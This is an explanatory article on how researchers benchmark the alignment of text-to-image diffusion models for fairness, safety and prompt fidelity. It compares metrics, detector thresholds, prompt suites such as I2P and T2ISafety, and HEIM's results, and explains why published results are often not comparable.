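# Benchmarking the alignment of text-to-image models: fairness, safety and controllability

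## What alignment means for image models and what a benchmark consists of

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download, or the GPT Image models in ChatGPT, produces an image from a written description called a prompt. Developers train these models on broad collections of pictures and captions from the internet. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces several common faults to that training: models get parts of the prompt wrong (often counts and colours), they reproduce violent, explicit or stereotyped material, and some of their images are of poor quality. Alignment means adjusting a model so that its images are acceptable and match what people want. A benchmark is a fixed test of whether the adjustment worked and how one method compares with another.

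### From noise to picture

Most text-to-image models are, or were, diffusion models. During training, the developers add noise to real pictures until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to remove it one step at a time. To make a new image, the program starts from random noise and applies the network repeatedly, often for a few dozen steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that guide each step towards a picture that fits the prompt. According to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024), Stable Diffusion runs this process on a compressed version of the image instead of on the pixels, which reduced the computation enough to make such models practical.

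The starting noise depends on a number called the random seed, and a new seed gives a new picture for the same prompt. A model can therefore produce a range of pictures for each prompt, and every test draws a sample from that range.

Many current systems are harder to define because the user reaches a multimodal model (one that handles both text and images) through a website or a programming interface, with other software in between. The Boogu Team's *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the report on an open image model, attributes the strength of closed systems such as GPT-Image-2 to the integration of several components, most of them undisclosed. OpenAI has disclosed some details. According to its developer page *Image generation*, a language model automatically revises the prompt before the image model runs. A longer OpenAI guide, also titled *Image generation*, adds that the company filters all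 prompts and all generated images. In ChatGPT, OpenAI runs a separate safety model that checks the input before generation and the finished picture before the user sees it. A test of such a service therefore measures the combined behavior of the rewriter, the generator and the filters.

### Two senses of "alignment"

Papers on image models use "alignment" both for how well an image matches its text and for how well a model's behaviour matches what people prefer or accept. Lamba and colleagues include both in one definition, listing closeness to the prompt, visual appeal and the avoidance of offensive images as goals of alignment.

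The confusion also affects how papers report results. *AlignGuard* (2024), which trains models to avoid harmful scenes, uses "alignment" for a low rate of inappropriate images and treats CLIPScore, an automatic score explained below, as a measure of image quality. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes CLIPScore as a measure of "image-text alignment". "Improved alignment" in two abstracts may therefore refer to two unrelated quantities. "Prompt fidelity" is a better name for how well an image matches its prompt, and it reserves "alignment" for adjusting models to human wishes and norms.

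Within alignment in that wider sense, three properties need separate definitions:

- Fairness is the degree to which the people in a model's images, counted over many images, match a target distribution, meaning a mix of demographic groups that the tester has chosen and stated.
- Safety is the degree to which a model avoids producing harmful images, including when a user tries to obtain them.
- Controllability is how far the user, by prompt or other input, determines what appears in the image and what does not. Prompt fidelity is a large part of it.

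Fairness, safety and controllability can conflict. A model that produces gore on request follows the prompt but generates an unsafe image. A model that varies the ethnicity of every person it draws may come closer to its target distribution but override a prompt that specifies an ethnicity. Liu and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for a more general problem, in which heavy optimisation for one measurable goal reduces a model's creativity, diversity and general usefulness. These conflicts are the main reason to measure all three properties on the same model under the same conditions. Separate papers that each measure one property can all report progress without recording losses in the other two.

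### How developers align a model

Training on a reward model starts with people, who look at two images for the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the chosen image the higher score. The developers then adjust the image model so that its output scores higher, often with a penalty for straying far from the base model, which is the model as it was before alignment. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry assumption about how scores relate to choices:

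P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score. If image A scores one point above image B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a reward score means little without another score from the same reward model for the same prompt.

Direct preference training uses the same pairs without a reward model. Developers train the image model to make the preferred image more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the base model. Liu and colleagues report that the makers of Stable Diffusion 3 aligned it this way.

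Concept removal changes a model so that it is unable, or less likely, to produce particular content, such as nudity or the style of a named artist. *SteerDiff* (2024) uses artist style as a test case. *The Illusion of High Utility* divides safety methods into those that alter the denoising network and those that retrain only the text encoder.

Filtering leaves the model as it is. Separate software refuses the prompt or withholds the finished image.

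Developers combine these methods. AlignGuard, for example, applies direct preference training to pairs in which one image is safer than the other. For a benchmark, the important difference is that a model still produces an image after concept removal, with something else in it, while a filter may return nothing. A test that scores only the images produced will therefore miss much of what a filter does, including the harmless prompts it blocks.

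### One prompt through the five parts of a benchmark

A benchmark for image models has five parts: a prompt suite, a generation protocol, a judge, an aggregation rule and a set of reporting rules. The prompt "three brown dogs and a black cat" can illustrate what each part does.

The prompt belongs to a fixed list called the prompt suite. Its designers can break each prompt into atoms, the smallest parts that someone can check. This prompt has six: the image has dogs, there are three of them, they are brown, it has a cat, there is one cat, and the cat is black. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) reviews earlier benchmarks and describes two common suites for prompt fidelity, GenEval and T2I-CompBench, that test details of this kind. Safety suites use quite different prompts. The I2P set, which SteerDiff uses, consists of 4,703 real user prompts that are likely to produce inappropriate images.

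The generation protocol fixes how the test images come about. *ToPO* (2026), a study of preference training, prints a "locked" protocol that gives an idea of the detail required. For T2I-CompBench it specifies:

- the sampling algorithm and 30 denoising steps
- a guidance value of 7.5, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the image
- no extra negative prompt (a text that lists what to leave out)
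- images of 512 by 512 pixels for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1024 by 1024 for the larger SDXL
- ten images per prompt with seeds 42 to 51 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and five with seeds 42 to 46 for SDXL.

With these settings, Stable Diffusion 1.5 would produce ten pictures of the dogs and the cat, and another laboratory using the same weights and software could produce nearly the same ten.

The judge is whatever decides whether an image passes. It can be a panel of people or, as in GenEval, an object detector that finds and counts the animals. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) describes a later move from detectors towards question answering and stronger judge models. Three automatic scores appear often in this literature.

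**FID**, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two collections of images and says nothing about any single one. An image classifier, typically Inception-V3, turns each generated image and each reference image into a list of numbers. Each collection then has a mean μ and a covariance Σ, and FID is the distance between the two:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. A set-up that SteerDiff calls standard uses 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. As Liu and colleagues point out, FID does not take the prompt into account. Shuffling the generated images among the captions would not change the score, even if a picture of dogs and a cat ended up under a caption about a tennis match.

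**CLIPScore** measures how well an image matches its prompt. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures with their captions to place images and texts in one shared space of vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the prompt's vector, usually multiplied by a constant, and higher is better. *The Illusion of High Utility* notes that the score inherits CLIP's weakness at counting and composition. A picture with four dogs, or with black dogs and a brown cat, may well score about as high as the correct one. CLIPScore also predicts people's preferences poorly. In a comparison that Liu and colleagues compile, it gave the higher score to the image people preferred in 54.3% of pairs from one dataset and 71.2% from another, where guessing would give 50%. People also choose by looks, so this comparison is a slightly unfair test of CLIPScore.

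**Visual question answering** uses a model that answers questions about an image. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) summarises two well-known versions. TIFA derives questions and expected answers from the prompt ("how many dogs are there?", "what colour is the cat?") and scores the image by the share of correct answers. DSG arranges the questions by dependency, so that the colour of the dogs counts only if there are dogs. A third version, VQAScore, uses one yes-or-no question about the whole prompt. Separate questions let a researcher see which atom failed, which is not possible with FID or CLIPScore. The weakness of the method is that errors by the answering model carry over into the benchmark, so if the model miscounts dogs, the score will reflect the wrong count.

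Aggregation turns the judge's verdicts into a number. Suppose four of the ten pictures are entirely correct and the other six have one fault each, a fourth dog. The model scores 40% if every atom in a picture must be correct, 90% if atoms are counted individually (54 of 60), and 100% if a prompt passes when at least one of its ten pictures is correct. All three figures accurately describe the same ten pictures. Aggregation matters even more for fairness, because fairness in the sense defined above can only be judged from the count over many portraits of a nurse.

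Reporting rules specify what a paper must state alongside its score. If a filter had blanked two of the six faulty pictures, the result could be four in ten or four in eight, so the paper must say whether the total includes the blanked pictures. It should also give the base model's score under the same protocol and the exact version of the judge. ToPO even names the revision of the T2I-CompBench scoring code.

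### Many benchmarks, little in common

Many benchmarks already exist. *WeGenBench* (2026) refers to "numerous benchmarks and evaluation protocols" and observes that the specialised ones tend to isolate a single dimension. There are also broader suites, such as HEIM (2023), and *T2ISafety* (2025) covers fairness, toxicity and privacy. The claim to examine is that alignment studies lack a shared benchmark that covers fairness, safety and controllability and fixes all five parts.

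Two safety papers written within months of each other are hard to compare because they don't share a benchmark. AlignGuard reports the proportion of inappropriate images on three prompt sets, and on I2P it lowers that proportion for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.36 to 0.11. *SafeText* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 and instead reports a removal rate for unsafe content, which exceeds 98.7% on four sets of manually written prompts. These figures don't show which method is safer. The scores for utility, meaning how well the model still serves harmless prompts, are just as hard to compare. SafeText reports an FID below 32.4 and AlignGuard reports 70.96, where lower is better, but the unmodified base model already scores 69.77 in AlignGuard's set-up, so the gap doesn't show that SafeText preserves utility better.

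Liu and colleagues call widely adopted, standardised evaluation protocols an open problem. Lamba and colleagues are more optimistic because they see researchers converging on a few reward models as evaluators. They also note that many papers start from the same versions of Stable Diffusion and use common prompt sets, which makes small improvements easier to measure. They have a point about these shared components, but a common prompt set fixes only one of a benchmark's five parts. Two papers can both use I2P with different seeds, judges and denominators. The convergence they describe is also mostly on general human preference, for which there are public datasets of human choices. It is much harder to find for safety, and a reward model that scores one image at a time cannot measure fairness, which is a property of a set of images.

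## How to tell whether two published results can be compared

Two results are comparable if the alignment method is the only thing that differs between them. A reader can check this by comparing the base model, the prompts, the generation protocol, the judge and its threshold, the utility test, and the denominator in both papers. The first three are the ones to check first because they determine which pictures the model generates. If any of them differs, someone has to generate new pictures before a comparison means much. A difference in the judge or the denominator is easier to fix, since anyone who kept the pictures can score them again.

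### The six checks

1. Base model. Unmodified models differ in how much harmful material they produce. Adeel Yousaf and colleagues, in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts, on pictures made from the I2P prompts. It found 613 in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 851 in that of version 1.5, or 39% more. The same alignment method can also work better on one version than on another. In *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), which removes guns from a model's repertoire, one type of attack still succeeds in 10% of cases on version 1.4 and in 2% on version 1.5.

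2. Prompts. Check the list itself, because one name can cover several lists. For an attack called SneakyPrompt, Yousaf and colleagues use 124 prompts, while *SteerDiff* takes its prompts from a set called NSFW_200. Averages over several lists need the same care. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that yield a harmful picture despite any safeguards. For unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, Yousaf and colleagues give an average of 67.6% over five prompt sets. Without the I2P prompts, the average over the other four would be 75.9%.

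3. Generation protocol. Different seeds add random variation, which shrinks as the number of pictures grows. A different guidance value, number of steps or prompt rewriter can push every result in the same direction, and more pictures won't remove that. An early paper on concept removal, *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), took both the prompts and the seeds from I2P and fixed the guidance at 7.5, so later authors could repeat its 4,703 pictures closely.

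4. Judge and threshold. Note the judge's name and version, the things it looks for, and the score above which it flags a picture. A mismatch here can change a result more than the alignment method does. *TEA* (2026) reports two judges' verdicts on the same pictures from FLUX.1-dev, a newer open model. NudeNet flagged 67.9% of them, and LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to rate safety, flagged 11.5%.

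5. Utility test. Both papers need the same test, the same number of pictures and the same scorer. Otherwise the method with the easier test appears to do less damage. Yousaf and colleagues compute FID on 10,000 pictures and SteerDiff uses 30,000 captions, and FID estimates tend to rise as the number of pictures falls. Their CLIPScores for the same unmodified model are 26.5 and 0.81, which are not even on the same scale.

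6. Denominator. A rate can refer to prompts, pictures or individual detections. Suppose each picture has a 20% chance of being harmful and a paper generates three pictures per prompt. The rate per picture is 20%, but about 49% of prompts will yield at least one harmful picture (if the chances are independent). The denominator also shows how little a small gap may mean. Three methods in Yousaf and colleagues' comparison score 0.8% on SneakyPrompt, which is one prompt out of 124.

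The last check needs extra care when results include filters. One table by Yousaf and colleagues lists attack success rates for commercial and academic filters in the same column as those for retrained models. According to a note, the filters' rates are based on filtering accuracy, not on NudeNet. Presumably, a prompt that gets past a filter counts as a success even if the resulting picture would have been harmless, which holds filters to a harder standard than the other methods in the table.

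### Start with the unmodified model

A quick test before working through the list is to compare the two papers' scores for the base model, which most papers report. If the papers match on all six points, those scores should be nearly equal. The attack success rates below are all for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Prompts | Yousaf and colleagues | *SteerDiff* |
|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual category | 34.3% | 46.29% |
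| SneakyPrompt | 42.7% | 69.35% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 80.4% | 95.70% |
| P4D | 82.4% | 95.21% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.1% | 83.10% |

The figures differ in every row, partly because the papers use different judges. Yousaf and colleagues use NudeNet, while *SteerDiff* counts a picture as inappropriate if either NudeNet or Q16, a classifier for a broad range of offensive content, flags it. Adding a second judge can only raise the rate, but *SteerDiff*'s figure for Ring-A-Bell is 15 points lower, so the prompts or settings must differ as well.

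In this case, such differences affect some methods more than others, which changes the ranking. On the sexual category of I2P, Yousaf and colleagues find that 1.1% of pictures are still harmful with AdvUnlearn, a safety method, and 6.3% with its rival MACE. In SteerDiff the figures are 21.13% and 17.43%, so MACE does better. Part of the reason may be that SteerDiff uses versions of both methods that remove only nudity, while Q16 can also flag pictures for other things. Even within SteerDiff, two tables give different results for its own method on the sexual category, 16.33% and 6.89%, although the base figure is the same in both.

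### A safety method that seemed to cost nothing

Differences in how papers test utility are easy to overlook. Yousaf and colleagues list how the papers behind twelve safety methods tested it. Seven used only COCO captions, one combined COCO with a human study, and one combined it with the LAION-400M dataset. The remaining three used other data: unsafe I2P prompts, the image classes that the method was not supposed to remove, and Parti-Prompts. One of the twelve papers reported no FID and another no CLIPScore, so some pairs of methods have no utility score in common.

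The team then ran eight earlier safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, all with 50 denoising steps and a guidance value of 7.5. They used FID, CLIPScore and the question-based test TIFA. For TIFA, they generated one picture for each of its 4,081 prompts and had a model answer 25,829 questions about the pictures.

DES retrains the text encoder so that unsafe prompts lead to harmless pictures, which cuts the average attack success rate from 67.6% to 1.0%. FID and CLIPScore show little loss in quality compared with the base model. FID improves from 17.23 to 16.23, and CLIPScore falls from 26.5 to 25.5. The loss is clearer on TIFA, where the share of correct answers falls from 76.3% to 71.6%. For questions about food it falls from 84.1% to 71.1%, while for spatial relations it hardly changes (52.9% to 51.7%).

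The paper reports these losses as 6.2% overall and 13.0% for food, but the first figure is relative to the base score and the second is a difference in points. The overall loss is 4.7 points, and the relative loss for food is 15.5%. A reader who copied both reported figures into one table would understate how badly food fares.

FID misses the damage because it doesn't use the prompts. CLIPScore also misses it, because one wrong ingredient or missing object barely changes a score for the whole picture. When Yousaf and colleagues calculated DES's mean CLIPScore for each question type, every type averaged near 0.30, including food.

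They trace the loss itself to the text encoder. For a set of B harmless prompts with vectors z₁ to z_B, each of length one, and mean z̄, they define the spread as

S = (1/B) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

and divide the aligned model's spread by the base model's. A ratio below 1 means that the prompts have moved closer together, which leaves the image model less information to tell them apart. For DES the ratio is 0.80 overall and 0.68 for food. Across the types of question, a lower ratio goes with a larger TIFA loss (r = −0.86).

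A correlation over eleven categories of one method is weak evidence, but the paper also reports attempts to reverse the effect. Adding a penalty for lost spread to DES's training raised its TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5. Adding instead a term that preserves the similarities between neighbouring prompts raised it to 76.0. With both, the score was 75.4 and the average attack success rate was 1.2%. This combination is SAGE, the method the paper proposes.

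The authors therefore have an interest in a test on which existing methods do badly and theirs does well. But there are reasons not to dismiss the result. DES also loses ground on GenEval, the object-based test (56.7 against 60.8 for the base model), though the authors left out two GenEval tasks because the base model already did so poorly on them. They also report an unfavourable result. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE's TIFA score is slightly below AlignGuard's (75.7 against 75.9), although SAGE is much safer in their tests.

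The "illusion" in the paper's title applies more to FID than to CLIPScore. In the paper's table, CLIPScore puts all nine safety methods in the same order as TIFA, except for a tie between DES and SLD. CLIPScore does fall when there is a serious loss, but by so little that the change could be mistaken for rounding error. FID gets the order wrong. It gives AdvUnlearn a better score (20.67) than SLD (21.85), although AdvUnlearn scores 63.1 on TIFA and SLD scores 73.9.

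If papers replace FID with a finer test, their results can be compared only if they all use the same one. The safety method STEREO scores higher than AdvUnlearn on TIFA (69.9 to 63.1) but lower on GenEval (46.7 to 54.2). TIFA scores also depend on the model that answers the questions. Yousaf and colleagues use Qwen-3-32B, whereas the original set-up used an older model, BLIP-2, so their score of 76.3 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is not comparable with TIFA scores from earlier papers.

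### Preference training and its different reward models

Papers on preference training look easier to compare because many of them use the same base models and public reward models. For example, *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) and *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) have nearly the same evaluation setup. Both test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL and report scores from the reward models PickScore, ImageReward and HPS, plus CLIP and an aesthetic score.

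The HPS scores, however, can't be compared directly, because the divergence paper uses HPS v2 and the smoothing paper uses HPS v2.1, and there is no fixed conversion between their scales. The smoothing paper also reports only means and medians, while the divergence paper adds win rates, which measure how often the aligned model's picture outscores the base model's. Results from the other scorers can in principle be compared, provided that the prompts and settings agree and the base models score the same in both papers.

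Win rates under different reward models are not directly comparable, even though they all run from 0 to 100%, because a win under one model may be a loss under another. In the comparison of reward models that Liu and colleagues compile, HPS v2 picks the image people preferred in 83.3% of pairs from the dataset HPD v2, and ImageReward does so in 70.6%. The two must therefore disagree on at least 12.7% of those pairs, and probably on more. If one paper reports a 60% win rate under HPS v2 and another reports 60% under ImageReward, the methods are not necessarily equally good.

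Reward models also tend to do best on the dataset they come from. PickScore leads on Pick-a-Pic with 70.5%, ahead of HPS v2 with 67.4% and ImageReward with 61.1%. An exception is that HPS v2 slightly beats ImageReward on ImageReward's own data (65.7% against 65.1%). Still, PickScore is a favourable metric for a model trained on Pick-a-Pic. Training on the reported score itself is a separate problem.

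The choice of reward model also affects training. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) trained with CLIP, PickScore and HPS v2.1 in turn. CLIP brought only limited improvement, while the other two produced images of similar quality. Two papers can therefore report different results because they optimised for different rewards, even if their training algorithms are equally good.

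### One detector at several thresholds

NudeNet gives each exposed body part it detects a confidence between 0 and 1, and testers choose the minimum confidence for a detection to count. There is no agreed minimum. Among papers from 2026, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* uses 0.45, *Beyond Text Prompts* uses 0.6, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses 0.8 to offset NudeNet's many false alarms. An image with a confidence of 0.5 therefore counts as a failure in the first paper but a success in the other two.

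*GEM* (2026) shows that whether a picture counts as safe can depend on the threshold. It scores pictures at a threshold of 0.6 but censors its figures at 0.2 to spare the reader. The paper warns that some pictures with censored patches are safe according to its metric.

Most authors choose a threshold to match someone else's. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.6 for FLUX.1-dev because the earlier papers on each model did. It also uses an older version of NudeNet for one prompt set and a newer version for three others. The paper notes that every method within a table gets the same treatment, so those comparisons are sound. But comparing the two models' tables can't show which model is safer, because the higher threshold favours FLUX.1-dev.

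On a fixed set of pictures, raising the threshold can only lower the unsafe rate or leave it unchanged. It is hard to tell from published results how much the rate falls, because the papers also differ in other ways. At a threshold of 0.8, *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* flags between 63.3% and 88.7% of the pictures from the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, depending on the prompt set. Yousaf and colleagues report 98.1% on Ring-A-Bell, one of those sets. A strict threshold could explain why the first paper's rates are lower, but so could different prompts or seeds. Estimating the threshold's effect would require scoring the same set of pictures at every threshold.

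The list of body parts counted as nudity can matter even more. SteerDiff counts buttocks, breasts, genitals and the anus. *Beyond Text Prompts* also counts feet, armpits and bellies. *ScaleErasure* (2026) shows the effect because it reports detections for each body part. Its base model, which builds pictures from coarse to fine instead of by removing noise, yields 1,042 detections on I2P, 485 of them armpits. UCE, a method for concept removal, reduces the total by 38%, to 646. Without feet, armpits and bellies, the count for the same pictures instead rises slightly, from 331 to 358.

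The breakdown also shows why reporting results relative to the base model does not make them fully comparable. UCE leaves 62% of the base model's detections in ScaleErasure, but 25% in Yousaf and colleagues' count on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses a similar list of body parts.

Researchers who replace a judge they distrust with a better one can no longer compare their results directly with earlier work. *TEA* attributes part of its remaining unsafe rate to NudeNet's errors but keeps NudeNet in its main experiments so that readers can make that comparison. In one of its tests, the method lowers the unsafe rate from 67.9% to 12.2% as measured by NudeNet (an 82% reduction) and from 11.5% to 0.3% as measured by LlavaGuard (a 97% reduction). *VisualErase* (2026) bases its main results on a stricter test of whether nudity is recognisable and adds a table for NudeNet alone at a threshold of 0.45.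 Reporting both the established measure and the better one is probably best for now, and it takes little extra work because the images already exist.

### How far shared models and scorers help

Liu and colleagues say results are hard to compare partly because studies use different evaluation prompts. PickScore was tested on captions from COCO and prompts from Pick-a-Pic, while ImageReward was tested on prompts from DiffusionDB and MT Bench. Liu and colleagues also advise researchers to choose prompts that suit the quality they want to measure. This is sensible, but if every team chooses separately, the number of prompt lists will grow. The advice will make results comparable only if teams agree on one list for each quality.

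Lamba and colleagues argue that shared models and scorers already permit incremental comparison. Their first example is PRDP, a method that was trained on more than 100,000 prompts using shared preference datasets. They suggest that researchers could try training a rival such as DRaFT at the same scale and measure the improvement. They also note that the Diffusion-KTO paper used ImageReward and PickScore to compare its method with the earlier Diffusion-DPO.

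This view is right about comparisons within a paper. When one team runs the old and new methods on the same base model with the same prompts and judge, the difference between the results is informative, whatever other teams do. The comparison of Diffusion-KTO with Diffusion-DPO and Yousaf and colleagues' test of eight safety methods are both of this kind. The PRDP example is different because it describes a comparison that someone could make.

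Chaining such results is much less safe. If one paper shows that A beats B and another that B beats C, we can infer that A beats C only if both papers measured the same thing. AdvUnlearn and MACE swap ranks between two papers that share a base model, a prompt category and one of their detectors, so sharing components is not enough to make results comparable. Reruns also depend on how well a team sets up its rivals' methods, and that team usually has its own method to promote.

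The case for comparing published results is strongest in preference training. A fixed version of a public reward model gives the same picture the same score in any laboratory, so papers that include their prompts, seeds and settings leave others little to guess. In safety work, if two papers report different results for the same base model, readers should trust at most the ranking of methods within each paper and should not compare numbers between the two.

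## What existing prompt suites and datasets capture

Most of the mismatches described above arose because each team built its own test. Anyone building a shared benchmark can save some of that work by reusing the prompts, labelled images, trained judges and large records of people's image preferences that earlier projects have published. The broadest early project is HEIM, which Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues presented in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2023).

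### HEIM: 26 models on one grid

Lee and colleagues found that earlier studies had covered only 11% of the possible pairings of models and aspects (the qualities being tested), and had left six of the twelve aspects untested. They then tested 26 models that were accessible in July 2023 on all twelve aspects, using 25 metrics and 62 scenarios, which are lists of prompts for a particular use. Some metrics are automatic and others come from crowd workers, with at least five people rating each image. Every model ran with its default settings.

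HEIM covers fairness, safety and controllability, but under other names. Its alignment aspect measures prompt fidelity, and its reasoning aspect tests counts and spatial relations. Its toxicity aspect tests safety with the I2P prompts. Its bias aspect is closest to fairness as defined earlier. CLIP assigns a gender to each image, another program estimates skin tone from the pixels, and the totals show how skewed the set of images is.

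HEIM also has an aspect called fairness. The team changed the gender words in ordinary captions, or rewrote the captions in African American dialect, and measured how far prompt fidelity dropped. About half the models did worse on the changed captions. The largest drop the paper mentions is 0.25 points on a five-point scale, for Openjourney on dialect. This is a useful test of whether a model serves different users equally well, but its results aren't comparable with counts of the people in the images. Labels differ in other papers too. The survey *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "security" for hidden triggers planted in a model, and *T2ISafety* treats fairness as a part of safety.

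No model led on every aspect. The paper summarises its results as win rates, the probability that a model beats another one picked at random from the set. The table gives win rates for a few models, including four strength settings of Safe Stable Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion that steers images away from unsafe content. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Prompt fidelity | Gender balance | Skin-tone balance | Safety |
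|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| minDALL-E | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Safe Stable Diffusion, weak | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Safe Stable Diffusion, medium | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Safe Stable Diffusion, strong | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Safe Stable Diffusion, maximum | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

The last four rows are close to what an alignment study should report. As the safety setting gets stronger, the safety score rises steadily. Gender balance improves a great deal between the medium and strong settings, which Lee and colleagues suspect is because the method suppresses sexual content. At the maximum setting, skin-tone balance collapses and prompt fidelity falls, but a paper that reported only safety would have recommended that setting.

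The minDALL-E row shows why a safety score needs a fidelity score beside it. This small model has the best gender balance of the 26 models and nearly the best safety score, but it is among the worst at following prompts. It may be safe mainly because it can't draw anything recognisable, harmful or not. DALL-E 2 scores well on both safety and fidelity, although OpenAI's own filter helped its safety score.

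Win rates are hard to reuse because they depend on which other models are in the set, so adding a new model changes everyone's score. They also hide the size of differences. With 25 rivals, a rise from 0.32 to 0.40 in the safety column corresponds to overtaking two of them, by any margin. The underlying rates are more informative. Several Stable Diffusion variants produced inappropriate images for over 10% of I2P prompts, while minDALL-E, DALL-E mini and GigaGAN did so for under 1%. These rates also need careful interpretation, because HEIM counts an image that Stable Diffusion's filter blacks out as inappropriate output from the model. That is reasonable for judging the model without its filter, but for a finished service it would count the filter's successes as failures.

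HEIM's code and images are public, and other researchers can add models to the framework. But the published comparison stops at July 2023, before any of the GPT Image models, and the best model tested placed and counted objects correctly in only 47.2% of cases on one of the reasoning tests. Later work mostly treats HEIM as a predecessor. *T2ISafety* and *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) both cite it, but *T2ISafety* built its own prompts and judge. *WeGenBench* compares itself with 16 earlier suites and omits HEIM. Narrower sets are reused more often, with safety papers repeatedly using I2P and papers on prompt fidelity using GenEval. Anyone considering building on HEIM should first check its results site for current models and expect to replace some of the judges.

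### T2ISafety: more categories and a trained judge

*T2ISafety* tests fewer properties than HEIM, but in more detail. It divides the subject into three domains (fairness, toxicity and privacy), 12 tasks and 44 categories, based on regulations and the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Midjourney. Toxicity has six tasks: sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity and disturbing content. Privacy covers public figures, identity documents and intellectual property.

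The whole collection contains 70,000 prompts, which the developers gathered from public datasets and filtered with the help of language models. The test uses only 2,669 of them: 1,787 for toxicity, 646 for privacy and 236 for fairness. The rest served mainly to generate images for training a judge. Combined with real photographs, these formed a set of 68,000 images. Two people labelled each image independently, and a third joined them when they disagreed.

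The labelled images may be the most reusable part. The developers used them to train ImageGuard, a judge built on an existing vision-language model. The labels appear to have improved the judge more than the changes to its design and training did. Ordinary training on the new labels raised its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, from 0.551 to 0.840 on the developers' test set. The design and training changes added only another 0.020.

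ImageGuard scores 0.779 on toxicity in that test set, against 0.470 for GPT-4o, though the comparison favours ImageGuard because it was trained on these exact categories. On three safety datasets from other teams, it scores between 0.68 and 0.70. For fairness, the commercial models refused to state the gender, age or race of people in the images, so a benchmark that uses such a model as its only judge could end up with no fairness scores.

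For toxicity and privacy, the suite reports the share of safe images. For fairness, it compares the people in the images with a target distribution in which every group is equally common. If p₁ to pₙ are the shares of the n groups, the score is

D = 1 − H / log n, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is the entropy of the mix, which is highest when all groups are equally common. D is 0 in that case and 1 when everyone belongs to one group. With two genders, a split of 57 to 43 gives a D of about 0.014, close to the score of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the best-known model tested. A split of 83 to 17 gives about 0.34, close to the score of HunyuanDiT, one of the most skewed. D doesn't show which group dominates, so a paper that uses it should also report each group's share.

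The abstract mentions 12 models, but the results table has 15. In all 15, race is further from an equal mix than either gender or age. The scores for race range from 0.204 for Stable Diffusion 3 to 0.833 for PixArt-α. A model would score about 0.833 if 95% of the people in its images belonged to one of the five racial groups and the rest were spread evenly over the other four.

SDXL is the safest model on toxicity, with 82.6% safe images against 64.2% for the next best and 36.3% for Vila-u, which comes last. Newer models were not consistently better. The text of *T2ISafety* describes SDXL as the best performer on privacy, but the table shows higher scores for Show-o (74.2%) and LlamaGen (72.0%) than for SDXL (67.2%). As with minDALL-E, a high privacy score could mean that a model protects public figures or that it can't draw their faces. *T2ISafety* doesn't test prompt fidelity, so it can't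 distinguish between these explanations.

The suite also gives a better view of concept removal than a nudity detector can. The developers tested four methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the toxicity prompts:

| Method | Sexual content | Violence | All toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 42.8% | 52.7% |
| ESD | 72.7% | 45.8% | 64.2% |
| SLD | 81.9% | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| UCE | 77.1% | 67.3% | 71.1% |
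| MACE | 89.9% | 76.1% | 79.9% |

The figures are shares of safe images. ESD looks effective on sexual content but does almost nothing about violence, which a test limited to nudity would miss. The developers did not run the four altered models on the fairness prompts, although they had those prompts. It is therefore unknown whether MACE's large gain in safety changes who appears in the images, but HEIM's figures for Safe Stable Diffusion suggest this is worth checking.

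### What human preferences leave out

The largest collections of human judgments about generated images are preference datasets, which were used to train reward models such as PickScore, HPS and ImageReward. The datasets differ in who judged the images.

- Pick-a-Pic comes from users of a web application. They typed their own prompts, saw two images and picked the better one or declared a tie.
- The first Human Preference Dataset recorded choices by members of a Stable Diffusion chat community. For the second version, its makers hired annotators to rank images from several models for the same prompt.
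- ImageReward relies on trained annotators, who rated images and ranked the candidates for each prompt.

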